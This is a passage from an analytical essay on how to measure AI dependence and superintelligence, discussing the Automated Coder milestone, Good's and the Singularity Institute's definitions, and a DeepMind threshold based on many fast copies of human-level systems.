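Failures at a single AI company would be a misleading measure of how much people depend on AI. A developer who uses OpenRouter can switch to another company's model in moments, so the failure of one model may do almost no harm even if dependence on AI as a whole is very high. Nobody will observe that overall dependence directly unless all the main services fail together. Researchers could estimate it roughly by asking firms how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, or by paying some of them to do it.

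Lifland and colleagues' August forecast contains a test of this sort, though they use it as a milestone of ability. They define an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would keep the AI and dismiss its software engineers. Such a company depends on AI more than on its engineers. The test is too strict to detect every case of dependence, because a company may need both. Google's engineers still guide most of its code changes, so Google would presumably keep them if it had to choose, but giving up AI could also hurt it badly.

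The level of technology, x, also needs a unit. For treatments against ageing, it might be the years of healthy life they add, and for AI, the length of the tasks it can finish. These units have no natural common scale, so the total D depends on how we choose to compare them. It is easiest to apply the definition to one technology at a time, but this loses some of what de Grey wanted, since he expected different technologies to speed each other up.

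### What it would take to measure intelligence

The intelligence definition avoids the question of what would happen without the machines, but it requires ranking minds. A University of Sydney article replying to Altman objects that "surpass" assumes a ladder of intelligence that does not exist. A system can be far better than people at proving theorems and worse at supervising a building site, and no fact determines how to weigh the two.

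This objection works well against giving intelligence a single score, but less well against Good's definition, which does not need one. A machine that beats the best person at every intellectual activity ranks above people no matter how the activities are weighted. In this respect, Good's stricter definition is easier to apply in principle than the Institute's, although nobody could ever list every activity. Ranking is hardest when a machine beats people at some activities but not others, as AI did in 2026.

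The University of Sydney article also argues that today's models improve only through training or engineering processes that people start, and that a model never rewrites its own parameters while in use. This counts against the claim that AI already improves itself unaided. It has little bearing on how intelligent the models are or how fast they improve, since a process that people start each week can still produce larger gains each time.

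It is also hard to decide what counts as one mind. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese article about Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*, describes a threshold for superintelligence that compares a system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. By this measure, machines of human ability can count as superintelligent if there are enough of them. If 1,000 copies of such a machine multiply tenfold every year, there will be 100 million after five years. If each also thinks a hundred times faster than a person, together they do as much thinking as ten billion people. In theory, they could do ten years' work for 30,000 experts in about 15 minutes, although no real project can be divided up so neatly.

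The Singularity Institute thought speed "comparatively unimportant", and by its definition these 100 million copies might include no smarter-than-human mind. Under the threshold in DeepMind's report, they would be a superintelligence. Better tests of individual copies could not resolve the disagreement, because both sides agree that each copy is about as intelligent as a person.
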